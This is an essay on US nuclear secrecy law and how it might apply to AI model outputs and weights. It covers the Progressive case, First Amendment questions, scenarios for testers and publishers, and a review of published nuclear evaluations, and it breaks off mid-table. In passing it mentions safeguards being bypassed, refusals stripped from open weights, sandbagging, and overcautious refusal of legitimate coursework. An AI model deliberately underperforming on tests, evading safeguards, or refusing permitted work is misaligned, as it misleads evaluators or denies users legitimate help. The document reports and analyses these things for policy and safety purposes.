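Some nuclear assistance is illegal even when it involves no secret information. Section 57(b) of the Act forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material outside the United States, unless a formal agreement specifically allows the activity or the Secretary of Energy has authorized it. The Department of Energy applies this prohibition through 10 CFR Part 810, which covers know-how and technical advice as well as physical work. Part 810 gives advance permission for much ordinary reactor work with listed friendly countries. Help with enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel needs specific permission regardless of the country.

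A company can break these rules without sending anything abroad, because Part 810 can treat giving controlled know-how to a foreign national in a California office as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals here. The rule matters for AI companies because they employ many people from other countries.

Part 810 exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, so a foreign member of an evaluation team can normally work with questions and answers from published books. The risk comes when a specialist adds unpublished know-how, for example by writing a rubric on enrichment from industrial experience, or by explaining to the team why a model's answer would fail in practice. Tests of tacit knowledge therefore carry more risk than tests of textbook knowledge. A team with foreign members could limit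 such questions to topics that Part 810 doesn't control, withhold the marking notes from those members, or ask the department for permission. Section 57(b) is about producing nuclear material, so for weapon design the main obstacle is Restricted Data.

A person can be penalized under the Act without intending to harm the United States. The Act allows a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation of section 57, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A willful violation is a crime. Prosecutors charged Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a nuclear engineer, in 2016, and he received two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese nuclear company without authorization. CSIS notes that he had no government clearance and was not stealing government information.

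### *United States v. Progressive*

The government has only once asked a court to enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned Howard Morland to write about the hydrogen bomb. The judge described him as a freelance writer who specialized in energy and nuclear weapons. According to Zhang and Henderson, Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and put together what he had collected from public sources. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", described how the bomb works. He finished it in February 1979.

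On February 27 the managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials decided instead that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data. They telephoned the magazine on March 1 and met its staff the next day, offering to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on March 7 that it would publish unless the government obtained a court order. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and heard full argument on March 26.

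The editors' main defence was that Morland had used information any diligent person could find. The government accepted that some of it was public but claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It also argued more broadly that it could restrict public-domain information once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

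The government's best-known witness was the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1950 the government had censored an article he wrote on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe stated that large parts of Morland's text described the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's programmes knew these ideas. The magazine's side used Bethe's article as a source for one of its affidavits.

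Warren sided with the government. The article contained ideas he could not find in public sources, and he found no correct public description of the type of design used in American hydrogen bombs. He also gave weight to Morland's skill, since Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and had to ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He reasoned that information a gifted person can work out from public material is not necessarily available to everyone else.

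He made fairly modest claims about harm. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work needs large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and move faster. As an example, he said French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed the mistake for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the secret was harder to find than the editors claimed.

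Warren wrote much less about intent. The government relied on section 224(b), so it had to show that the editors had reason to believe someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The editor, Erwin Knoll, had stated that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe the opposite, but he hardly explained why. Zhang and Henderson conclude that he assumed the mental element once he had decided the information was harmful.

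That criticism seems fair, but Warren's findings record that officials had told the editors twice, before the case began, that publication would give other nations an advantage. These warnings are some evidence of what the editors had reason to believe. A tester who ignores a letter from the department is in much the same position as *The Progressive* was, while one who has never heard from the department is in a better position.

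Warren's findings also don't fully match the wording of the Act. Section 224(b) requires reason to believe that someone "will" use the data to do harm. Warren found that the article "could" help a nation move faster and "could" shorten the time it needed, then concluded that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage. He did not explain why he went from "could" to "will".

The judge's deciding consideration was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but later courts or legislators could repair that damage, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. This reasoning takes little account of probability. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it will outweigh any loss of free speech, and a judge could use the argument to stop almost any technical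 article about nuclear weapons.

Warren was reluctant to issue the order. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered to appoint a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to negotiate over the disputed passages. According to a newspaper report from that week, the Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer replied that the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren said he was disappointed, because the case might set "a dangerous precedent". He then issued a preliminary injunction barring publication of the article's Restricted Data until a final decision.

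The case never reached a final decision. The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeals court had ruled, the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter that described how the bomb worked. The government no longer had a secret to protect, so it dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 in a brief entry that gave no reasons, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

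### The First Amendment dispute

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Courts are especially hostile to a "prior restraint", an order that blocks publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that the government might stop publication of troop movements in wartime, but very little else. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

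The born-secret rule is hard to reconcile with this tradition. It binds private people who never agreed to keep secrets, and its definition is so broad that they may have to ask the government before they publish. Critics can also point out that secrecy about nuclear weapons limits debate on one of the most important questions a democracy faces. Morland later made a version of this argument, which Mark and Scher quote. He wrote that because the definition includes the use of weapons as well as their manufacture, it removes from free speech the one public policy that has put the nation's survival at risk.

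The government can reasonably answer part of this. Outsiders who discuss information covered by the definition commit an offence under section 224 only if they intend harm or have reason to believe it will follow, so most debate about nuclear policy is unaffected. Warren accepted that the Act, as applied to *The Progressive*, was neither too vague nor too broad. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details of the bomb to discuss government secrecy. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and not protected by a specific Act of Congress.

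The Act's reach therefore depends largely on how strictly a court reads the words "reason to believe". The Act is fairly narrow if the government must prove that a particular speaker had good grounds to expect harm. But Zhang and Henderson think Warren treated the danger of the information as enough proof. On that reading, the requirement protects hardly anyone who publishes, and the critics are right about how much speech the rule covers.

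Section 227 is harder to defend in this way because it does not require harm. That is reasonable for someone who learned a secret in a government laboratory and promised to keep it, but less so for an employee of a federal contractor who works out a detail of weapon design at home, if the section covers that case.

A later Supreme Court case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), gives the government some further support. The Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups "material support", even training in peaceful conflict resolution. As Mark and Scher point out, the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But the case concerned help for particular groups under a criminal law, not an order to stop a magazine from publishing. It would help the government more against someone who coached a terrorist group than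 against someone who published a paper for anyone to read.

The government would probably win a case against a person who knowingly gave a working weapon design to a hostile state. Its position is much weaker against an author who wants to publish a combination of public sources, particularly if experts disagree about how much it would help anyone. Warren remarked that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions on the issues before him.

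### How much authority the case has

Courts and lawyers still cite *Progressive* because there is little else to cite. Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for classification decisions. Mark and Scher are more cautious. They note that the opinion does not bind courts elsewhere and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on born secrecy. Their caution is justified and could go further, because one trial judge's decision does not bind others even in the same district.

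The ruling was also preliminary. To grant the injunction, Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win. He relied on written statements, without a trial at which lawyers could question the experts. Nobody faced criminal charges, so no jury had to decide beyond reasonable doubt what the editors had reason to believe.

Warren's opinion leaves unclear how much the result depended on the Act. He called the existence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, but he also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction without one. A later judge could read the case as an endorsement of born secrecy or only as a decision about one unusually dangerous article. Under either reading, the judge would also have to consider whether an injunction can work when other people can piece together the same secret, as they did in 1979.

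## Can a model's answers or weights be Restricted Data?

The Act predates language models by decades, and no court has applied it to one. Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, argue that the Act may well cover what a model writes and, in some cases, the model itself. They wrote partly to ask whether the Act would override state AI laws, but their argument also matters to anyone who tests or releases a model.

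The Act's born-secret rule restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produced it. A model can combine public facts into an explanation that nobody has published. If that explanation tells a reader how to build a bomb, it is Restricted Data, and a developer whose model gives it to a user has communicated Restricted Data. If the developer has warned the public that its models could one day help people build nuclear weapons, the government could cite the warning as evidence that the developer had "reason to believe" harm would follow.

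Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even if a model draws only on public sources. That seems too confident, because the government would have to win on every step of its argument, and only the step about origin is reasonably secure.

### Text without a human author

Section 11(y) defines Restricted Data by its subject and does not mention an author. If an undergraduate working alone can create Restricted Data, a computer presumably can too, even if Congress was thinking of people. Part 1045 places its duties on persons who generate information. When a model generates it, those duties can always fall on the people who choose the questions and keep the files.

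The SILEX case left it unclear whether privately developed information is Restricted Data before the Secretary of Energy signs a determination, and the same uncertainty applies to text an AI model generates.

### New combinations and wrong answers

Zhang and Henderson compare models to Howard Morland and John Aristotle Phillips, who both worked from public information. Phillips described himself as a below-average physics student, so on this argument a model can produce Restricted Data without being brilliant, though it has to select the right facts from a very large public literature and combine them correctly.

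It is hard to decide whether a model's answer is Restricted Data without knowing whether the answer is correct. In the *Progressive* case, Hans Bethe told the court that Morland had described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb. A model's answer comes with no such assurance, and it may be wrong even when it sounds confident. An earlier version of 10 C.F.R. Part 1045 defined information as "facts, data, or knowledge itself". A false statement about a weapon is not a fact or knowledge, and it is "data" only in a loose sense. A vague answer is even less likely to qualify, because officials usually presume that general descriptions of how production processes work are unclassified.

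The government can fairly reply that section 11(y) does not require data to be accurate, and that one correct and sensitive detail in a long answer is no less secret even if nine others are wrong.

A model's answers are harder to classify when it answers the same question inconsistently. Suppose a tester asks for a figure 20 times and gets 20 different figures, one of them right. The model has hardly revealed the figure, since the tester cannot tell which one is right. If 18 of the 20 answers agree on the right figure, the tester has good reason to trust it, and the case for calling the answer Restricted Data is much stronger. The Act contains no guidance on where to draw the line between these two cases.

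### Who communicates the answer

A prosecutor relying on section 224 has to identify someone who had Restricted Data and communicated it. The Act punishes persons, so when Zhang and Henderson write at one point as if the model itself would be liable, they presumably mean the developer.

Morland wrote his article and his editors intended to print it, so nobody doubted who was communicating. This is less clear when a model answers a user's question, because nobody at the company has read the answer and an expert user may have supplied much of its content. If the answer did not exist until the user asked for it, the developer can also argue that it never had the information it allegedly passed on.

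Legal scholars similarly disagree about whose speech a model's output is under the First Amendment. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all, and describes several rival views. Some scholars think existing law leaves room for a sufficiently complex AI to have its own speech rights, while others treat the output as the programmers' speech. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Henderson and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley were inclined to protect AI output, partly because of its creators' rights but probably more because of its users' rights, including the right to listen.

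That view is consistent with what Henderson later wrote with Zhang, because the Act also restricts some speech by people. But the more an output belongs to the user, the less obvious it is that the developer has communicated anything. And a user who gets an answer from a model and reads it alone has not communicated it to anyone.

The government's best argument concerns closed models, which run on the developer's own computers. The developer communicates, in the ordinary sense of the word, when those computers produce text and send it to a customer. Telephone companies also carry secrets, but nobody prosecutes them, mainly because they do not know what their customers are saying. A developer's liability would therefore depend heavily on what it knew.

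If a developer instead publishes the model's weights, users run the model on their own computers and the developer sends them no answers. If the developer communicated Restricted Data, it did so when it released the weights.

### A developer's warnings as evidence

Zhang and Henderson think a court could infer a developer's state of mind from the danger of the information, much as Judge Warren did with the editors of *The Progressive*, especially if the developer had predicted that danger. They cite a warning from Anthropic as an example. In October 2024 Anthropic recalled warning about a year earlier that advanced models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, and said it now believed it was "substantially closer to such risks".

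But a company can warn that models will eventually help people build weapons without knowing that the model it is releasing can explain a specific point of weapon design. "Reason to believe" is hard to prove against a developer that did not know the data existed. Treating general warnings as evidence would also discourage developers from publishing them.

However, a court would probably not consider the warnings alone. Internal records might show that the developer's own experts drew alarming answers from the model and that managers released it unchanged. A public warning, together with such records, would help show that the managers understood what they were doing. Safeguards would count in the developer's favour, because a company that trains its model to refuse and filters its conversations has some reason to believe that dangerous answers will not reach users, at least until it learns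 that the safeguards fail.

A developer that never tests its model faces less legal risk on this point, because it has less reason to expect harm. Unfortunately, the law therefore gives some advantage to developers that don't know what their models can reveal.

The government does not need to prove any of this before it investigates. Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs. Prosecutors rarely bring cases over Restricted Data, so a developer seems more likely to face this kind of inquiry than a criminal charge.

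### Whether weights can contain data

Weights are a harder case than answers because nobody can read the information in them directly. What a model has learned about a subject is spread across many numbers, and researchers generally cannot identify which ones encode a particular fact.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be born secret if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The model would then be secret from the moment training encoded that information. They also mention that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information may be secret. This distinction would be of little practical use at present, because a developer could not reliably identify those weights, let alone remove them and be sure that none of the information remained.

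It is debatable whether "data" can exist in weights before anyone extracts it. The weights could be compared to an encrypted bomb design, which is presumably still Restricted Data even though it looks like noise to anyone without the key. In this comparison, the weights contain the secret and a question to the model is the key. The model could also be compared to a trained physicist who may be able to work out a secret, but nobody would call her brain Restricted Data before she had done so.

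The wording of the rules somewhat helps the government. The earlier version of Part 1045 defined a document to include any product that "contains or reveals information", whatever its physical form. It separated the information from the medium that holds it, so an official could treat the weights as the medium and the nuclear facts as the information. The department replaced that version in 2018, so the definition is only a guide to how officials have thought about such questions. Section 224 of the Act covers documents and objects "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Its list of objects includes a "model", though Congress surely meant a physical one.

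These words do not settle the question, because a calculator also reveals information that nobody stored in it. The better comparison probably depends on how the model produced its answer. If a leaked document was in the training data and the model can recite it, the weights contain the document much as a compressed file would. If the model reasons its way to a new result, that result seems to exist only once the model writes it down.

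Zhang and Henderson raise a version of this problem when they discuss AI systems that could do scientific research on their own and use software tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets. If such a system ran simulations for a week and arrived at a design detail, neither the weights nor the simulation software would have contained that detail beforehand.

Testers will often be unable to tell whether a model recalled an answer or reasoned its way to it. A rough guide is how much the questioner has to contribute. If a short, ordinary question produces the same detailed answer every time, it is natural to say that the information was already in the model. Saying so is much less natural if an expert had to steer and correct the model over 50 exchanges, because some of the information then came from the expert.

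### Open weights and closed models

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models with open weights, which anyone can download, and closed models. A developer can filter what a closed model sends to users. They suggest that if the filter works, perhaps only the model's outputs are born secret, not the model itself. Filtering is extremely difficult with open weights, because whoever runs the model controls the computer and can leave the filter out.

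Zhang and Henderson's distinction is sensible as policy, but it does not fit the Act's definition very well. A bomb design is still Restricted Data when it is locked in a safe. Likewise, if a model's weights contain Restricted Data, they contain it whether or not the developer filters the model's answers. The filter affects whether the developer communicates the information to anyone. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding who might break section 224 than for deciding what is Restricted Data.

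This correction should not much reassure the developer of a closed model. If the model's weights were Restricted Data, every engineer who worked with them would need an access authorization, and the company would have to keep the weights in a classified environment. It could hardly go on selling the model in the ordinary way. These consequences are so drastic that a judge would probably look for a way to avoid them, for instance by holding that data exists only once someone can read it. Zhang and Henderson's version, in which a filter keeps the model outside the category, reaches a similar result with less support in the Act's text. It also depends on filters that work, and Zhang and Henderson describe safeguards added after training as fairly porous.

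The practical difference between open and closed models is clearer than the legal one. The developer of a closed model can add a filter overnight, retrain the model or withdraw it. In July 2026 the law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Anthropic's Mythos family of models was no longer available to the public for the time being. News outlets had reported that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of their safeguards. The firm added that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

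Once a developer publishes weights, people copy them to their own computers and to other websites, and some retrain them to remove the refusals. The developer can stop offering the file but cannot recall or correct the copies, so a weakness discovered two years later affects every copy that exists by then. Zhang and Henderson therefore treat open weights as the most urgent case for government guidance.

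### What the First Amendment might protect

A developer or user in court would probably argue that the First Amendment protects the model or its output. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms*, rules on when to protect machine-made work without a meaningful human contribution have been developing in copyright law for nearly a decade, but not in First Amendment law. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* recounts a lawsuit over a chatbot's output that might have helped resolve the First Amendment question, but the case settled without a definitive answer.

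In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher predict what courts would do, and they reach different conclusions about a model's text, algorithms and weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, published the analysis and calls it a starting point, noting that Mark did most of the work and that the subject is outside the team's expertise.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text a model produces. They see the model as a tool, like a paintbrush that its owner does not fully control, and a person who uses it to say something is still speaking. They do not expect courts to treat the model itself as a speaker. Listeners have rights too, which is why the Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher accept that even instructions for a biological weapon would count as speech, so instructions for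 a nuclear weapon would have to count as well.

They also think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. That protection matters little under the Act, since general training software contains no nuclear information.

They argue that weights deserve less protection because nobody uses billions of numbers to express an idea to another person, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. They rely mainly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged export controls on an encryption program he had written. They read the decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as protecting the readable version of his program but not the object code.

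This support is weaker than it looks. A Lawfare article explains that the trial court called even object code protected "language", but the Ninth Circuit's opinion was later withdrawn on procedural grounds, according to Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*. AEI quotes another appeals court, which protected code because it can "convey information capable of comprehension and assessment by a human being". Weights do not meet that description, which supports Mark and Scher's conclusion for a different reason. The question is still open, and *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) is devoted to it.

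In a case about weights, each side's argument about the Act would weaken its position on free speech. To bring the weights under the Act, the government would have to argue that they contain information about nuclear weapons, but the more information they convey, the more they resemble speech. If the developer insists that weights are meaningless numbers until someone runs them, it has a good argument that they are not "data concerning" weapons but a poor one that they are protected expression.

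If Mark and Scher are right about text, the government could still restrict it if the restriction were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few interests are more compelling than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so the dispute would mostly be over tailoring, where the breadth of section 11(y) would hurt the government. To stop publication in advance, the government would also have to meet the much stricter test for a prior restraint, which is difficult when nobody in open court can say whether the model's answer is correct.

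Mark and Scher also discuss schemes that require a speaker to get permission before speaking. Unless such a scheme is content-neutral, courts expect it to provide clear standards, prompt decisions, and access to a judge, and they expect the government to bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher were considering proposals to license AI models, but a lawyer could argue that the review requirement in Part 1045, which has no clear threshold, must meet the same conditions.

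If they are right about weights, the government could restrict a release more easily than it could censor a transcript. Courts have generally upheld controls on what software does, even when they disagreed about whether software is speech. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and the trial court declined to dismiss the charge.

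The government would still have to persuade a judge that Congress gave it this power. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so the Energy Department's view that "data" includes weights would be only as persuasive as its reasoning. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political significance. The department could point to its clear authority over Restricted Data under the Act, but blocking the release of a general-purpose model because a small part of it concerns weapons is a much larger step than withholding a document. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for new legislation on AI, and think no existing agency can broadly restrict the release of models.

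### A tester who cannot tell whether the answer is right

Suppose a physicist on a developer's safety team is testing an unreleased model, and she has never held a security clearance. The model outputs a specific, plausible detail of weapon design that she cannot find in any textbook.

She does not commit a crime under the Act merely by asking the question or having the answer on her screen, provided she does not intend to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. She has no right to see the classified information she would need to check whether the detail is correct. If the answer might contain Restricted Data, Part 1045's protection and review duties apply to her.

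Whether the detail is Restricted Data is arguable, and she cannot settle the question. The less she knows about weapons, the less reason she has to believe that the detail is secret, which weakens any case against her for showing it to a colleague. An experienced specialist who recognizes the detail as sensitive is at greater legal risk. If the company is a federal contractor, section 227 may apply to both of them, and good intentions are no defence under that section.

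A cautious tester would stop that line of questioning, because each further question could make the answer more precise. She would also avoid checking the answer by calculation, because confirming it would turn what might have been a guess into something closer to a fact about weapons. A friend at a national laboratory could not help her, because a person with access to Restricted Data must not comment. Pasting the answer into another company's model would tell her little and put it on more computers.

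The company should let as few people as possible see the record, remembering that logs, backups and automatic marking systems may already hold copies. Its lawyers can contact the department, describe the subject in general terms and ask how to send the file securely. Deleting everything first would be unwise, since officials may want to examine the record. They may take the file and explain very little, because telling the tester that the detail is correct would itself give her Restricted Data.

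She can still do most of her job. Her colleagues can train the model to refuse the whole topic without knowing whether this answer was right.

### An academic who wants to publish a transcript

An academic gets a similar answer from a public model and wants to print the conversation in a paper to show that the model is unsafe. Of the three cases, this is the closest to *Progressive*, because a person has chosen to publish a particular text. Whether a machine can be a speaker hardly matters here, because the academic is a speaker. Even a court that agreed with Salib about AI outputs would have to consider the academic's own right to publish.

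The review requirement in Part 1045 also applies here. People with good motives can still face an injunction, as the editors of *The Progressive* did.

The academic could argue that the model or its developer generated the material, so the duty to submit it falls on them. This is not very persuasive, because the academic asked the questions and saved the replies. A stronger argument is that anyone can get the same answer from the same public model, so printing it adds little to the danger. The government would respond that readers of the paper don't have to find the right questions themselves and, if the academic comments on the answer's accuracy, also learn which parts to believe. Warren took a similar view of Morland's skill in selecting facts.

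The academic can usually make the point about safety without the technical content. A paper can state that the model gave detailed answers on weapon design and describe in general terms how the author judged them, while leaving out the questions and answers. Readers will have less reason to believe such a paper, but the developer can check the claim if the author reports it privately.

If the transcript itself seems essential, a cautious author would submit it to the department before sending it to a journal, posting a draft or sharing it with referees, some of whom may be abroad. An author who disagrees with the department's response should consult a lawyer. Publishing after a specific official warning would give the government much better evidence of "reason to believe" than a general warning about AI could. If a transcript covers only basic physics, the author can normally publish it without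 asking anyone.

### An open-weight model already in circulation

In the last case, a developer publishes a model's weights, and six months later a researcher finds that the model reliably explains a sensitive point of weapon design. By then many thousands of people may have copies.

Publication has not declassified the information, and the developer cannot recover the copies. In judging the original release, a court would have to consider what the developer had reason to believe at the time. A prosecution under section 224 would be very weak if the developer had run sensible tests and found nothing alarming, but much stronger if its own experts had reported the problem and it went ahead anyway.

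Lawyers could disagree about whether the weights are Restricted Data and, if they are, whether the developer commits a new offence by continuing to offer them once it knows what the model can disclose. The second question poses the greater legal risk to the developer, because each download could count as a new communication and the developer could no longer plead ignorance. The same reasoning could apply to a website that keeps hosting the file after an official has warned it. Ordinary users face less risk, because someone who downloaded the model to write software did not intend to harm the country and probably does not know that the model can discuss weapon design.

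An injunction would be of doubtful use once thousands of copies of a model exist. The *Progressive* case ended because a newspaper published one letter, and the copies would be harder to suppress than that letter. A judge could still order the developer to stop distributing the file, but might reasonably doubt that slowing its spread a little would justify the order.

The government would also have trouble warning people. If officials announce that a named model reveals nuclear secrets, they confirm that its answers are worth having and tell every interested government where to find them. If they say nothing, people will keep copying the model's weights. Quietly asking the developer and the main hosting sites to remove the model seems the least bad option, although a popular model's sudden disappearance would also attract attention.

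A cautious developer would stop offering the weights while it asked the department for advice, and would not publicly explain why. It would also check its newer models for the same weakness before releasing them. The researcher who found the problem should report it privately and, like a company's own tester, not try to verify the answer. A host that receives an official request would be wise to comply first and dispute the law afterwards.

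## Testing with unclassified material only

A developer with no cleared staff can learn a fair amount about what its model knows. It can ask the model questions from the open literature, set harmless tasks that call for similar skills, let uncleared specialists question the model, and check whether it refuses dangerous requests. These methods don't remove the legal risk of recording a sensitive answer, but none of them requires a tester to seek out Restricted Data.

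### What an uncleared tester can do

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest test to rerun on every new version. Speed matters because new models can come out in quick succession. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between November 9 and November 18, 2026.

A model may have read a textbook during training, so questions from that textbook can test whether it can supply a public fact, but they are a poor way to predict how it would handle something unpublished. A model that recalls facts well may reason badly. In its July 2026 biology tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic avoided this problem by using unpublished genetic sequences from the firm Dyno Therapeutics. A nuclear specialist could similarly test a model with original calculations about civilian reactors.

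A proxy task replaces a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs some of the same skills. A nuclear proxy might ask the model to find the mistake in a reactor calculation or to plan a routine radiation measurement. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a set of questions about unusual but harmless biology, which it called "weak proxies" for developing new biological weapons. It used them partly because they did not create hazardous information. This reason is stronger in the nuclear field, where the hazardous information may also be Restricted Data.

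Expert conversations can turn up problems that the author of a fixed test missed, but the results depend on which experts the developer hires. When three chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic in 2026, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. A developer with a small panel of nuclear experts can expect some similar disagreement.

Secrecy interferes least with refusal tests, because the marker needs no answer key and only has to check whether the model helped or declined. A good refusal test also includes harmless requests, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives the example of an overcautious system that refuses legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. Marking is harder when a model declines a request but then offers some general advice, because an uncleared marker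 may not be able to tell whether the advice reveals sensitive information. Uncleared test writers also don't know every topic that officials consider sensitive, so their tests may miss some of them.

### The o1 tests of 2024

OpenAI's tests of o1 combined multiple-choice questions, expert conversations and a check on refusals. The model is now several generations old, but OpenAI described the tests in enough detail to show what unclassified methods can establish.

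The 222 nuclear engineering questions focused on topics relevant to nuclear nonproliferation, such as radiation detection, reactor physics, enrichment technology, theft of nuclear material, and weapons design and physics. The finished version of o1, which had refusal training, beat the older GPT-4o by 20 percent.

The finished o1 scored 70 percent on the 87 harder questions. OpenAI divided these questions into nine topics, averaging fewer than ten questions each. Most topics concerned radioactive sources, sabotage and getting past detectors. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, concerned making a nuclear bomb or its fuel.

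OpenAI compared o1's 70 percent on the nuclear questions only with the scores of its other models, so readers can't tell whether a good student or only a good specialist would score that high. For a comparable set of biology questions, OpenAI did report human scores. The median expert scored 57 percent, and experts answering by consensus scored 80 percent. Guessing also inflates the nuclear score. If each question had four options, a model that knew 60 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70 percent.

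Before questioning the version of o1 without refusal training, the nine experts learned OpenAI's risk scale and took a 20-question quiz on it. In the final ratings, 32 conversations were Low, 10 were Medium and none were High or Critical. Four conversations were first rated High, but additional experts lowered all four ratings.

That review could only correct false alarms, because nobody rechecked the conversations that the first expert had rated Low. There were also only 42 conversations. Even if they had been a random sample, finding no High ratings among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

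The finished o1 refused every prompt that the experts had rated Medium or High, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of Low for nuclear and radiological weapons. But it did about as well on the 87 questions as the version without refusal training, so the training seems to have changed what the model would help with but not much of what it knew.

OpenAI's conclusion that the finished o1 "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing such weapons therefore depends partly on the model's refusals. Someone who stole the weights or got past the refusals would have a model that had received ten Medium ratings. The conclusion is also limited because OpenAI, as it acknowledges, used no classified information or Restricted Data.

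### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish now

Both companies have since given nuclear weapons a less prominent place in their published assessments.

In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as one category, rated from low to critical. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* still uses this category and rates o3-mini as Medium. A combined rating reveals little about nuclear risk, because any of the four threats could account for it.

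In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological risk in a separate group called "Research Categories", for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and more advanced tests for these areas.

Severity is unlikely to be the reason OpenAI treats nuclear risk as a research category. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it sets a high bar for the harms it covers, but a nuclear explosion would meet it. Sandbagging, another research category, is when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and it is also difficult to measure. A lack of good tests may therefore be part of the explanation, though OpenAI may also think the nuclear risk is less immediate.

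OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, still lists nuclear weapons among the key risks that OpenAI assesses and mitigates. The framework commits OpenAI to a process but does not report how any particular model performed.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. The capability threshold in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two narrower weapons thresholds, one for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons and the other for new ones. The table of weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 contains no nuclear test, and the summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports on chemical and biological risks but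 not nuclear ones.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that could replace or greatly speed up large research teams, and it gives weapons development as one example of a field where this would be dangerous. In principle, that could include a nuclear programme. But Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold based on the pace of its own AI research and whether the model could replace the company's staff, neither of which measures nuclear knowledge.

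These omissions may reflect priorities, since Anthropic said in its first Risk Report that it was concentrating on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks. It still addresses nuclear risk by relying on NNSA, which has tested Claude with secret knowledge, and by running a classifier to detect worrying nuclear conversations. There may therefore be a nuclear result that Anthropic can't publish. An outsider who reads only the system cards can't tell whether there was a recent test or, if there was, whether its secret result was reassuring or alarming.

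The testing agreements that Google DeepMind and xAI signed with CAISI also don't show that anyone has asked their models a nuclear question.

### What a public score can establish

Suppose a project succeeds only if all ten of its technical steps are right. Public sources cover seven steps, and the other three are secret. An uncleared tester can grade a model's answers only on the seven public steps. The table gives invented figures for three models, with success on each step independent of the others.

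| Model | Chance of being right on each public step | Chance of being right on each secret step | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance of getting the three secret steps right |
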